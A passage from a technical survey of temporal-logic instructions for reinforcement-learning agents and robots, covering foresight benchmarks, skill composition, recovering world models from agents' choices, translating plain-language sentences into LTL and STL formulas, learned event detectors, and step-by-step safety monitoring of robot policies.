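Short-sightedness does not hurt performance on most of the tasks in the table, so Jackermeier and colleagues tested foresight separately. In the simplest test, the agent's first step takes it onto one of two conveyor belts, which it cannot leave. Both belts pass the first k − 1 places in the instruction, but only one ends at the last place. The correct belt changes at random with the instruction. The test resembles the locking-doors example, but the mistake takes longer to become visible.

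With two or more places, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, which matches the calculation for the doors. GCRL-LTL plans a complete path, but it still failed because its policy is given only the next place, which lies on both belts. The methods that give the policy the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 places.

A harder version has the same logic, but the agent must first find the belts and then search a room for each place, and it gets no reward until it has visited them all in order. The methods with foresight did much worse on this version as the sequences grew longer. Some of the ten training runs learned the task perfectly, some always chose the same room, and some never learned to get any reward. Even a policy that could use the information in principle has to reach the reward by chance often enough to learn that the information matters.

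In ZoneEnv-NM, a modified version of ZoneEnv, every green zone vanishes until the episode ends if the robot drives into a purple one. A robot that still has to visit a green zone must therefore keep away from purple until it has done so.

| Method | Receives the whole task | Success in ZoneEnv-NM |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | Yes | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | Yes | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | No | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | Yes | 67.5% |
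| GCRL-LTL | No | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | Yes | 44.2% |

SemLTL's policy receives a description of the whole remaining task but does no better than the myopic methods. The researchers conclude that conditioning a policy on the full task does not ensure that it learns to look ahead.

Another experiment increased the number of propositions by adding colours to the robot arm's training environment. The tasks stayed the same and involved up to eight colours. Every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with its reduced observation. StructLTL was the best of the others with up to nine colours and then declined sharply. By 11 colours, GCRL-LTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success. The policy has to learn which sensor readings belong to which colour, so each new colour gives it more to learn. The methods with foresight must also handle a set of possible task sequences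 that grows exponentially with the number of colours. GenZ-LTL with the reduced observation avoids the problem because a person has already specified which readings count as "reach" and which as "avoid". A robot in a real building might need more than 11 propositions for the doors alone.

None of the six methods tested combines foresight, a large vocabulary and independence from hand-made preprocessing. All of them need an accurate labelling function with privileged access to the simulator's state, although other researchers have begun to train event detectors together with the policy.

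### Putting demonstrated skills together at run time

The agents above learn by trial and error in simulators. Robots that handle objects learn more often from demonstrations, and nobody can demonstrate every combination of skills. Seven skills give 7⁵ = 16,807 possible five-step instructions. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the formula out of training.

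They train two networks on the same recordings. The first, a diffusion policy, generates short sequences of actions that resemble the demonstrations, and can generate many different ones from the same situation. The second takes one of these sequences and predicts which propositions will hold after the labels next change. These predictions replace the robustness scores of earlier methods, which give no guidance for a proposition such as "the light is on". As long as the light is off, the score is the same whether the hand is moving toward the switch or away from it.

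When an instruction arrives, the program builds its automaton and gives each state q the value γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions from q to acceptance. It then scores each proposed movement by the expected value of the next automaton state. For example, if the instruction is "open the drawer, then switch on the light" and γ is 0.9, the starting state is two transitions from acceptance and has value 0.81, while the state after opening the drawer has value 0.9. A movement with an 80% chance of leading to an open drawer scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.819. The robot carries out the higher-scoring movement, updates the automaton and gets new proposals.

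The main test used CALVIN, a simulated table with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The policy learned from six hours of recordings of people playing with the objects. The method succeeded in 94.3% of runs on average across six composite instructions, including conditional and cyclic ones, with 50 runs per instruction. Two comparison methods planned state sequences that satisfied simple instructions every time, but the accompanying movements rarely produced those states. Zoellner and colleagues adapted the comparison methods to these tasks themselves.

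They also added safety rules that were absent from training, such as keeping the gripper open while closing the drawer. Without adjustment, the robot completed the task and obeyed the rule in 14% of runs on average. Adding a step that slightly changes the chosen movement to increase its safety margin raised this to 92.7%. Robustness is useful here because these rules concern positions and angles, where the margin changes gradually. On a real arm trained on 130 demonstrations, the method succeeded in all five trials of a task that required pouring alternately into two bowls for three rounds.

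The researchers describe the controller as deliberately greedy and do not guarantee that it fulfils every instruction. It predicts only one change ahead, so in front of the two locking doors it would rate both blue squares equally and choose the wrong room half the time. Predicting several changes ahead would help, but it would require demonstrations that contain longer combinations, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The second network also predicts each proposition separately, so if it gives "drawer open" and "drawer closed" a probability of 50% each, the program assigns 25% to the drawer being both at once.

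### What competence at long goals implies

An agent that reliably chooses the right action must in some sense know what each action leads to. Richens and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem in 2025. As *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, if an agent is close to optimal over a large set of goals with up to n successive steps, an observer can recover a model of the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The error of the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem applies even to an agent that learned by trial and error and has no component designed as a model.

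The recovery works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks it is that pushing a sticky door opens it. In the version of Lu and colleagues, the agent may pursue either of two goals, and its first action reveals which one it has chosen:

- in n attempts, the push works exactly r times;
- in n attempts, the push works exactly r + 1 times.

If the push works with probability p, the two goals are equally likely to succeed when p = (r + 1)/(n + 1). A competent agent chooses the first goal if p is below this value and the second if p is above it. The observer repeats the question for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes where the agent's choice changes. With nine attempts, the dividing points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. If the true probability is 0.32, the agent chooses the second goal for r = 0, 1 and 2 and the first for r = 3. The observer concludes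 that p lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and estimates 0.35.

With a perfect agent, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 here. Lu and colleagues prove that for an agent whose chance of success falls short of the best possible by a fraction δ, the bound becomes

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n when δ is small. In one comparison with n = 100, the older bound on the error was 5.3 percentage points and the new one was 0.67.

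They also dropped the assumption that the agent is good at everything. They proved that if a deterministic, memoryless policy is less than optimal, then for any permitted shortfall there is a goal long enough that the policy falls short by more. Small deficits compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent stages does only 37% as well as possible on all of them together. Their method therefore certifies individual transitions, such as picking up a key or opening a door, and leaves the rest uncertified.

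To check that the agent is competent at that transition, the certificate requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. This requirement is hard to avoid, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent that plans well in the real world from one that would plan well in a world that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues show that for an agent that performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal.

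The theorems also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes doors that lock for good. In the experiments, the agents planned with explicit models that the researchers had built from limited samples. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent easily found a key and a door when they were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they were at uncertified ones. These experiments confirm that the method can locate the accurate parts of a known model, but they do not test whether networks such as those of LTL2Action or StructLTL contain a model.

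## 2020 to 2026: translating human sentences into formulas and detecting the events they name

The agents in the previous section started with a correct formula, and in nearly all the experiments they got the truth values of the propositions from a simulator. A household robot receives a spoken sentence, which has to be translated into a formula, and it must use its camera to determine which propositions are true.

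### One sentence, three formulas

"Do not enter the room until the stove is off" has at least three readings. In the table, "room" is true while the robot is in the room and "off" is true while the stove is off.

| Reading | Formula | Stove stays on, robot stays out | Stove goes off and on again, then robot enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stove must go off at some point, and the robot stays out before that | ¬room U off | Violated | Satisfied |
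| The robot stays out before the stove goes off, which may never happen | (¬room U off) ∨ G ¬room | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The robot may be in the room only while the stove is off | G(room → off) | Satisfied | Violated |

The first and second formulas give different results on the trace { }, { }, { }, …, in which the stove stays on forever and the robot stays outside. The second formula is the "weak until" mentioned in the first section. The third formula gives a different result from the other two on the trace {off}, { }, {room}, { }, …, because the other two stop applying once the stove has been off for one step.

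Under the first formula, a robot that can switch the stove off by remote control has a reason to do so, even if somebody is cooking. If the only switch is inside the room, the robot cannot reach it without breaking the rule, so it fails unless somebody else turns the stove off. Under the second formula, it can simply wait outside. If the instruction is meant to keep the robot away from a hot stove, most people would probably want the third formula, although it is the furthest from the wording.

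### Placeholders and grammars

Early translators accepted only sentences in a restricted grammar, or matched them against templates. By 2023, researchers were using large language models, which can handle freer wording. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reviews these systems. nl2spec breaks an instruction into parts and has a language model translate each one. Lang2LTL and NL2TL first replace the names of places and events with simple words or placeholders. "Visit the bakery, then the bank" and "visit the reactor, then the exit" both become "visit prop_1, then prop_2", so a model that has learned to translate one can translate the other.

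Replacing the names can itself cause errors. NL2TL has a language model rewrite the sentence with placeholders, and such a model may change other words too. In one example, the model dropped "eventually", which the translation depends on. English and colleagues' system, GraFT, avoids rewriting. A small model gives each word a number, which is 0 if the word belongs to no proposition. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", it gives "asset" and "it" the same number, and likewise "24th avenue" and "there". On sentences with 11 to 15 propositions, this method was right at least 95% of the time, while rewriting by GPT-4 was right about 70%.

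A second model then translates the sentence with placeholders, one symbol at a time. An unrestricted model chooses each symbol from a vocabulary of more than 32,000, but the grammar of temporal logic permits at most 20 at any point. GraFT removes the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.3, another permitted symbol 0.2, and forbidden symbols 0.5 in total, the restriction raises the correct symbol's probability to 0.6. GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model does not have to learn the grammar from examples.

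The restriction guarantees a well-formed formula, but that formula may still mistranslate the sentence. For example, ¬room U off and room U ¬off are both grammatical but have different meanings.

### High scores on familiar formulas

With 2,000 training examples, GraFT correctly translated 99.1% to 99.9% of the 1,000 test sentences from each of three datasets. NL2TL translated 86.7% to 98.2% correctly, depending on the dataset and the language model it used for the placeholders. The tested version of nl2spec, which used a small commercial model without further training, translated 68.4% to 78.6% correctly.

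These datasets contain thousands of sentences but few distinct formulas. One has 2,130 sentences and only 39 distinct formulas when placeholders replace the propositions, and the other two have 142 and 188. A translator can do well by recognising which of a small set of familiar patterns a sentence expresses. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which dataset they left out.

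A score also measures only agreement with the reference formula, which may leave something out. To illustrate the task, English and colleagues translate "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room). This formula fixes an order that "and" may not imply, and it doesn't mention the box. Unless "green_room" means that the box is in the green room, a robot can satisfy the formula by going to the red room and then the green room without pushing the box.

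In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a more varied test. A program randomly generated 897 different formulas and added an equivalent formula, written differently, for 578 of them. Fixed rules turned each of the 1,475 formulas into a literal English sentence, and three language models each paraphrased it, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly without examples in its prompt and 69.0% with a few. GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% and 66.8%. Accuracy was lower for formulas that were larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators, or needed larger automata to check them.

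Some of the errors were in the test itself, because the language models that paraphrased the sentences had evidently often changed their meaning. The researchers inspected paraphrases that every model had mistranslated and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. Because they inspected only sentences on which every model had failed, the corrections could hardly lower the scores. The random formulas, some with up to 80 operators and propositions, are also unlike most household requests, so the results reflect the limits of translation more than everyday use.

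### Unseen shapes and small computers

The most recent comparison, by Schön and colleagues, includes a test in which no formula has the same arrangement of operators as any formula in the training data. They wanted a translator that fits on a robot, so they replaced text generation with multiple-choice questions. For simple instructions, a small model answers a fixed list of questions in one pass, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. For nested instructions, it builds the formula from the outside inwards, choosing the symbols at each level. It needs five passes for

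G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)),

choosing first G, then →, then street_5 and U, then ¬ and house_4, and finally parking_lot_2. A wrong choice near the top carries over to everything below it.

| Test | Sentences | Multiple-choice translator | Best local language model, after fine-tuning | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and objects not known in advance | 678 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
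| Unseen formula shapes | 1,992 | 66.3% | 52.2% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The two large models were each run once, in remote data centres, and had not been trained on the tasks. Even they mistranslated about a quarter of the sentences with unseen shapes. On a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, the multiple-choice translator takes about a second for a simple instruction and 7.5 seconds for a nested one. It does best on the mine rover, whose designers had listed every possible kind of command and all 36 propositions in advance. Its error rate there is 4.6%, or about one command in 22, and some of the rover's commands involve explosives.

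Instructions with quantities bring further sources of error. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, translate into signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities and whose operators have time limits. "Within half an hour, be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more" becomes

F[0, 1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89),

in seconds, metres and metres per second. A model that gets every operator right but forgets to convert feet to metres sends the aircraft to more than three times the intended height. Ye and colleagues therefore have the language model pass such calculations to ordinary programs. In their collection of 28,880 sentences in English and Chinese, 73% require at least one calculation. Verbs can be ambiguous too. "Rises above 80 degrees" may describe the moment of crossing the threshold or any time spent above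 it, and their annotators treated it as a crossing only if the sentence said so explicitly.

### Translators that decline to answer

A translator that returns a formula for every sentence does so even when its uncertainty is high. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that computes two measures of uncertainty and accepts or withholds each formula.

- **Back-translation.** A language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original sentence. The worse the match, the higher the doubt.
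- **Repetition.** The translator translates the sentence several times. If seven of ten formulas are equivalent and the other three differ, the doubt is 0.3.

The average of the two is the translation's score. To decide how high a score is acceptable, the program uses sentences with known translations. It sorts them by score and finds the highest threshold for which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (number of sentences + 1) ≤ α,

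where α is the error rate that the user is willing to tolerate. With 199 sentences and α = 5%, the left side may be at most 10/200, so the program can raise the threshold as long as it accepts no more than nine wrong translations. This is an application of conformal risk control, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It guarantees that on average at most 5% of new sentences lead to a formula that is both accepted and wrong, provided that the new sentences come from the same source as the known ones.

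The 5% is a share of all sentences, so if the program withholds half of the translations, up to 10% of the accepted ones may be wrong. How many it must withhold depends on how well the score separates wrong translations from correct ones. If a translator is wrong 30% of the time and α = 5%, the program could accept 75% of the translations with a perfect score but only 17% with a useless one. In one test with GPT-5.2 and STL, a randomly chosen wrong translation had a higher doubt score than a correct one about 65% of the time, using either measure alone, compared with 50% by chance. With a fine-tuned model and a language for spatial relations, the figure was 87%.

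ConformalNL2LTL, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues describe, builds the formula by answering a series of questions, and it refers questions with uncertain answers to a stronger model or the user.

Both measures of doubt can miss the ambiguity in the stove example. A translator that always renders "until" as U gives the same formula every time, so repeating the translation reveals no disagreement. If the back-translation is "the robot stays out of the room until the stove is off", it matches the original and has the same ambiguity. The system of Bayat and colleagues has the same weakness. It shows the user an English version of the formula for approval, and its fixed rule renders φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds". A user who meant the weak reading could easily approve it.

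### How well people read and write formulas

Asking the user to check the formula itself is no safer. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, recruited 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants judged whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants.

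The participants also tended to approve what they saw, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on faulty ones. This bias is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on users to catch faulty translations. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that formal specifications are inherently interpretable. They recommend presenting the formulas better and training the people who check them, and want both measures tested before researchers repeat the claim.

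Writing formulas is also difficult. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the mistakes people make with LTL in three written surveys and a fourth round in which participants thought aloud. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners. The surveys had three types of question. Translating from English into LTL, which people must do to use the logic at all, produced far more errors than the other two.

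One mistake was to read U as the weak until. Some people wrote (x U y) ∧ F y, which is correct but redundant because x U y already requires y to happen. They probably thought it didn't. The researchers systematically classified only wrong answers, so misconceptions behind correct answers like this one may be more common than their counts suggest. *Little Tricky Logic* also notes that participants in one round were used to a tool that checks what a formula means, and that using it may have reduced their errors.

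Short sentences can also be hard to translate. "The light is red exactly once" is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that the light is not red until some point, is red at that point, and is never red again. It is easy to write F(red ∧ X G ¬red) instead, which requires only that the light is red at some point and never again afterwards. A light that is red five times and then stays green satisfies that formula. *LTL Tutor*, an online tool from the brownplt research group at Brown University, gives learners exercises and feedback based on common misconceptions.

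### Asking about behaviour instead of formulas

A person who cannot tell the stove formulas apart can still answer a question about a particular case, such as "The stove stays on all evening and the robot stays outside the whole time. Has the robot done what you asked?" If the answer is no, the person meant the first formula. If it is yes, they meant one of the other two, and asking about a robot that enters after someone has turned the stove back on will show which.

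A program can find such cases. To compare φ and ψ, it builds an automaton for traces that satisfy φ but not ψ, and another for the reverse. Any trace that either automaton accepts is a suitable question. If neither accepts any, the formulas are equivalent and no question is needed. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this idea to find a formula without requiring the user to read or write one.

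In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants each pickup to be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The program starts with two labelled traces. The user accepts {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}. The program then asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup. It first searches for formulas that agree with this hint. At one point it has two candidates:

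- G(pickup → F X deliver), a delivery at some later step after every pickup;
- G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), the same with no other pickup in between.

The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies only the first candidate. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates that candidate and every other formula that it satisfies. The program reached the intended formula after 16 questions about traces, including the two at the start. Without the hint, it needed 20.

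Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas based on patterns that people use in practice. The program identified every formula when it compared its current guess with all remaining candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events could occur, and 2.5 when only sequences possible in a particular environment could. It sometimes had to choose among 5.1 million candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

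The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the formula and never made a mistake. A person might mislabel a trace, and the method would then permanently discard the intended formula, because it removes every candidate that disagrees with a label. The person may also have no opinion about an odd case, or form one only on seeing it. The guarantee also assumes that the intended formula is within the program's size limit. Gavran and colleagues had earlier used a similar method for robots. Their program derives a few candidates from an example and a description, then asks users about behaviours that distinguish them. According to Roy and Huang, this restricted set of candidates may not include the intended formula.

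### Small detection errors over ten events

A correct formula is useful only if the agent can tell when its propositions are true. Suppose a robot has to reach ten places in order, taking 20 steps to get to each, and an automaton tracks its progress using a camera-based detector. The detector can miss an arrival or report that the robot has reached the next place before it has. If the errors are independent, the probability that the automaton follows all ten events correctly is as follows.

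| Missed arrivals | False reports per step | Probability of tracking the whole task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% |
| 1% | None | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% |
| None | 1% | 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13% |
| None | 0.1% | 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.90 × 0.82 = 74% |

False reports do more damage than misses at the same error rate because there are 200 chances for a false report and only ten for a miss. They are also harder to correct. After a miss, the robot can stay where it is and give the detector another chance to notice the place, although successive images of the same scene tend to produce the same mistake. After a false report, the automaton moves on and never returns to the earlier state, so the robot skips a place. If it makes no other mistake, its automaton still records a completed task.

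### Learning what the words refer to

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train the event detectors on examples instead of writing them by hand. They compare the agent to an employee whose boss says to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*". The employee understands the structure of the instruction but does not know what the two nouns mean.

Their agent first trains a classifier on recorded runs in which every state is correctly labelled, for example as "red" or "triangle". It can then learn any task described by a reward machine over these labels, using the classifier as its labelling function while it practises. Nobody has to supply a reward for the new task or recordings of anyone carrying it out.

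If the agent rarely encounters a red triangle by chance, the machine seldom gives a reward. The agent therefore also learns from the recordings to estimate how close it is to making each label true, and combines the estimates. For "red and triangle" it takes the smaller of the two, so estimates of 0.8 for red and 0.3 for triangle give 0.3. The result can be misleading, because next to a red circle and a blue triangle both estimates are high even if the nearest red triangle is far away.

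Li and colleagues tested the method on a grid that the agent sees as images and on a simulated robot arm. They report that the method learned tasks absent from the recordings, and that methods that learn to associate whole instructions with behaviour failed with the same limited data. They used the true labels to judge success, but the agent cannot access these labels while it learns a new task. If the classifier mistakes orange objects for red ones, the agent is rewarded for going to orange objects, and nothing in its training corrects the error.

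In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train an agent without labelled recordings. The agent is given images, the formula, and the same rewards as in LTL2Action. A network estimates which proposition each image shows, and an automaton for the formula converts the sequence of estimates into a predicted reward. If this differs from the agent's actual reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network's estimates.

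One instruction may not contain enough information for a network to learn what the symbols refer to. Under "visit the egg and the apple in any order", a network that confuses the two objects predicts every reward correctly. If the agent also practises "visit the egg, then the door", the confusion produces wrong predictions. In experiments, training on many instructions gave the network enough information. The agent follows new instructions the same way as LTL2Action. It did almost as well as with perfect labels, both in a Minecraft-like grid and in a continuous navigation task, and clearly outperformed the 2020 agent of Kuo and colleagues, the only earlier method for this problem.

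The method assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step. It also needs correct rewards during training, and calculating those rewards requires detecting the real events. A simulator can do this easily, but in a real kitchen somebody would have to watch the robot and judge its attempts.

### Detectors that the agent only partly trusts

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic translation with automatic detection. A language model takes a description of the task and generates the reward machine and its propositions. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then identifies which propositions hold in each image. It does not have to judge progress on the task, which such models do poorly. They may, for example, rate an image as closer to success merely because it comes later in a sequence.

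Since the vision-language model makes mistakes, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming that it is in one of them. Take a machine with two states, "no coffee yet" and "coffee fetched". Suppose the robot is at the coffee machine in 5% of steps, and the detector reports "coffee" in 90% of the steps in which it is there and in 10% of the others. After one report, the probability that the robot has really been at the coffee machine is

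(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

After a second consecutive report it is 0.54, and after a third it is 0.69. If fetching coffee earns a reward of 1, the agent receives 0.32 after the first report and another 0.22 after the second, so a single false report no longer earns the agent the full reward.

The calculation depends on the assumed 5%. With the same numbers, each step without a report adds a chance of about 0.6% that the detector has missed a visit. After 100 such steps, the agent would assign a 44% probability to having the coffee, even if it had never been near the coffee machine. In RM-VLM, a language model supplies these starting probabilities, which can differ between states of the reward machine, and also writes physical constraints into the reward machine. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" has no effect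 while the drawer is locked.

In a grid, a robot manipulation task and a three-dimensional world, RM-VLM succeeded more often than other methods that obtain rewards from vision-language models. It still needs some correct labels, because the researchers estimate the detector's error rates by comparing its outputs with the true labels on some of the recorded runs.

Detection errors cause a further problem when the agent has to discover the reward machine itself. JIRP, described earlier, looks for the smallest machine that agrees with every stored trace, so one false label can lead it to a wrong machine. Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. It sets a penalty for disagreeing with each trace, and a solver minimises the length of the machine's description plus the penalties it incurs. Suppose a machine of length 6 disagrees with one doubtful trace, whose penalty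 is 3, and a machine of length 12 agrees with all of them. The solver chooses the shorter machine because its total is 9 rather than 12, and treats the trace as a probable detection error. If more such traces accumulate, their penalties eventually outweigh the extra length.

The agent learns a new machine whenever it completes a run that its current machine probably does not accept. In environments with discrete and continuous states and several levels of noise, it performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than a recurrent network that relied only on its own memory of the history.

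## 2022 to 2026: robots and language-model agents instructed in plain language

Translating an instruction into a formula and training detectors for its propositions can both introduce errors. Since 2022, researchers have also built agents that skip both steps and use the plain-language instruction as the goal. These agents start from models pretrained on large amounts of text and images, so they already associate a spill with a sponge. But without an automaton, they need another way to track what they have done, and they have no exact test for when an instruction is complete.

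### SayCan

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a paper from Google, described SayCan, which combined a language model with a set of short skills for a mobile robot in a kitchen, each with a description such as "find a sponge". A language model on its own might respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. SayCan therefore scored each skill by multiplying the probability that the language model gave its description as the next step in answering the request by the estimated probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The second probability came from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a skill's learned value approximated its chance of success.

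Suppose the robot has not yet seen a sponge, and the numbers are as follows.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The robot looks for a sponge. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores all the skills again. It repeats this after each skill until the language model gives stopping the highest score. The growing list of completed steps tracks progress, as the automaton's state does. The language model's input includes the whole request, but the chance of success is estimated only for the next skill. In front of the two locking doors, the product of the language model's score and this chance would not reflect which room contains the red square.

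In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of the 101 instructions tested and carried it out successfully for 74%. On long requests, most failures occurred because the language model stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The model also had trouble with negation, which prohibitions depend on.

### From a sentence to motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the set of skills with a single network that takes camera images and a sentence and outputs motor commands. Two examples from 2025 are Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, so they don't need a reward. The model learns what a sentence requires only from the recordings that people have paired with similar sentences.

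*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a policy as a function of the current observation and the instruction. A policy like this has no memory, so it would fail in the corridor unless the coffee was visible in the image.

Some newer models add memory. Other systems put a planner above the VLA. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (September 2025), for example, a second model reasons about the task and gives the VLA one step at a time. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies this arrangement and classifies a task as long if it takes significantly longer than the recordings the VLA learned from. In one run on a real robot, the planner detected that a piece of fruit was in the wrong place and had the robot correct the mistake.

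Game agents have similar difficulties. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (November 2025) follows typed or spoken instructions in video games, using a Gemini model to reason about the instructions. DeepMind reported that it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA but still struggled with very long tasks and had a short memory.

Success falls with the number of steps because errors accumulate. RoboFlamingo, a 2023 model, followed chains of five instructions at a simulated table that differed from the tables in its training data. It completed the first instruction in 82.4% of chains, the first two in 61.9%, the first three in 46.6%, the first four in 33.1% and all five in 23.5%. It therefore completed each later instruction in only 71% to 75% of the chains that reached it. One likely reason is that each instruction starts from wherever the previous one left the robot and the objects. Later models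 have done considerably better on the same test.

An automaton can reduce this decline. In a two-dimensional navigation task, Zoellner and colleagues trained their controller only on recordings of trips to a single goal, then gave it sequences of up to five goals, and it succeeded every time. After each goal, the automaton advances, and the controller again has to make only a short trip like those in the recordings. The success rates of two methods that generate whole trajectories from the formula fell quickly as the sequence grew.

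### Monitoring every step of a robot's run

A benchmark that checks only the final state cannot tell whether a robot closed a jar before lifting it. Peng and colleagues therefore wrote safety rules in LTL on finite traces (LTLf) for 200 simulated household tasks and compiled each rule into an automaton that reads the run step by step. The jar rule has the form

¬lifted W closed,

where W is the "weak until" from the stove example, so a robot that does nothing obeys the rule. The automaton only observes. The run continues after a violation, so a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely.

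Seven policies each made 3,000 runs. Three were VLAs that had not been trained on these tasks. They completed almost none of the tasks, but 78% to 83% of their runs had no violations. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. The other four policies had learned from demonstrations that completed the task and obeyed the rules. They completed 7.5% to 29.8% of tasks safely, and 6% to 21% of their successful runs contained a violation. Two of these four had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but the first broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and the second in 17.5%.

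To separate care from inactivity, Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into two factors:

violations per run = share of runs with contact × violations per run with contact.

For π0.5, training on the demonstrations raised the share of runs with contact from 41% to 84% and lowered the share of those runs with a violation from 54% to 21%, so the violation rate across all runs fell from 22% to 17.5%. A smaller model, SmolVLA, also became safer in runs with contact, but its violation rate across all runs rose from 17% to 37%. In two of the six groups of tasks, every policy had a safe completion rate below 2%, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem.

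In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. Each grasp, for example, is an occasion for the rule that a robot must hold an object steadily until releasing it. An ordinary automaton would stay in its failure state after the first bad grasp, so their program resets it once the robot has recovered. They tested seven policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task. On the more complex of two benchmarks, the violation rate rose from about 0.03 per occasion in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. If a task had 20 independent occasions, the chance of a run without violations would be 54% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. Longer tasks are therefore more likely to include a violation, both because they offer more occasions and because the robot handles each one less reliably.

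More capable policies were not consistently safer. On the simpler benchmark, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per occasion (correlation −0.99). On the complex one, they tended to have more (correlation +0.66), but with only five policies this could easily be chance. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had a violation rate of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for all runs. A test that checked only the final result would have missed these violations.

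The monitors take little computing time. *SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a similar tool, reports about 0.5 milliseconds per step to evaluate the rules and 3.3 milliseconds to extract the necessary facts from the simulator, compared with 15.7 milliseconds for the policy itself. A real robot would have to get those facts from its sensors. Huang and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using their rules outside a simulator, because noisy detectors would make the verdicts less reliable.

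A designer can also include the rule in the instruction. Peng and colleagues found that adding it in English during training raised π0.5's score on the jar tasks from 61 to 74 but lowered its score on stacking tasks from 70 to 62. Writing the rule as a formula also raised the jar score and lowered the stacking score. *Logic-VLA* (2026) proposes a quadcopter policy that receives a sentence describing the task and a separate formula in signal temporal logic specifying the requirements.

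### One reward for the whole attempt

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions that read a file, run a program or send money. Developers often train such agents with a single reward per attempt. For example, an agent receives a faulty program to fix, makes dozens of tool calls and stops. The reward is 1 if the program then passes every test and 0 otherwise. Where no test exists, another language model may grade the transcript.

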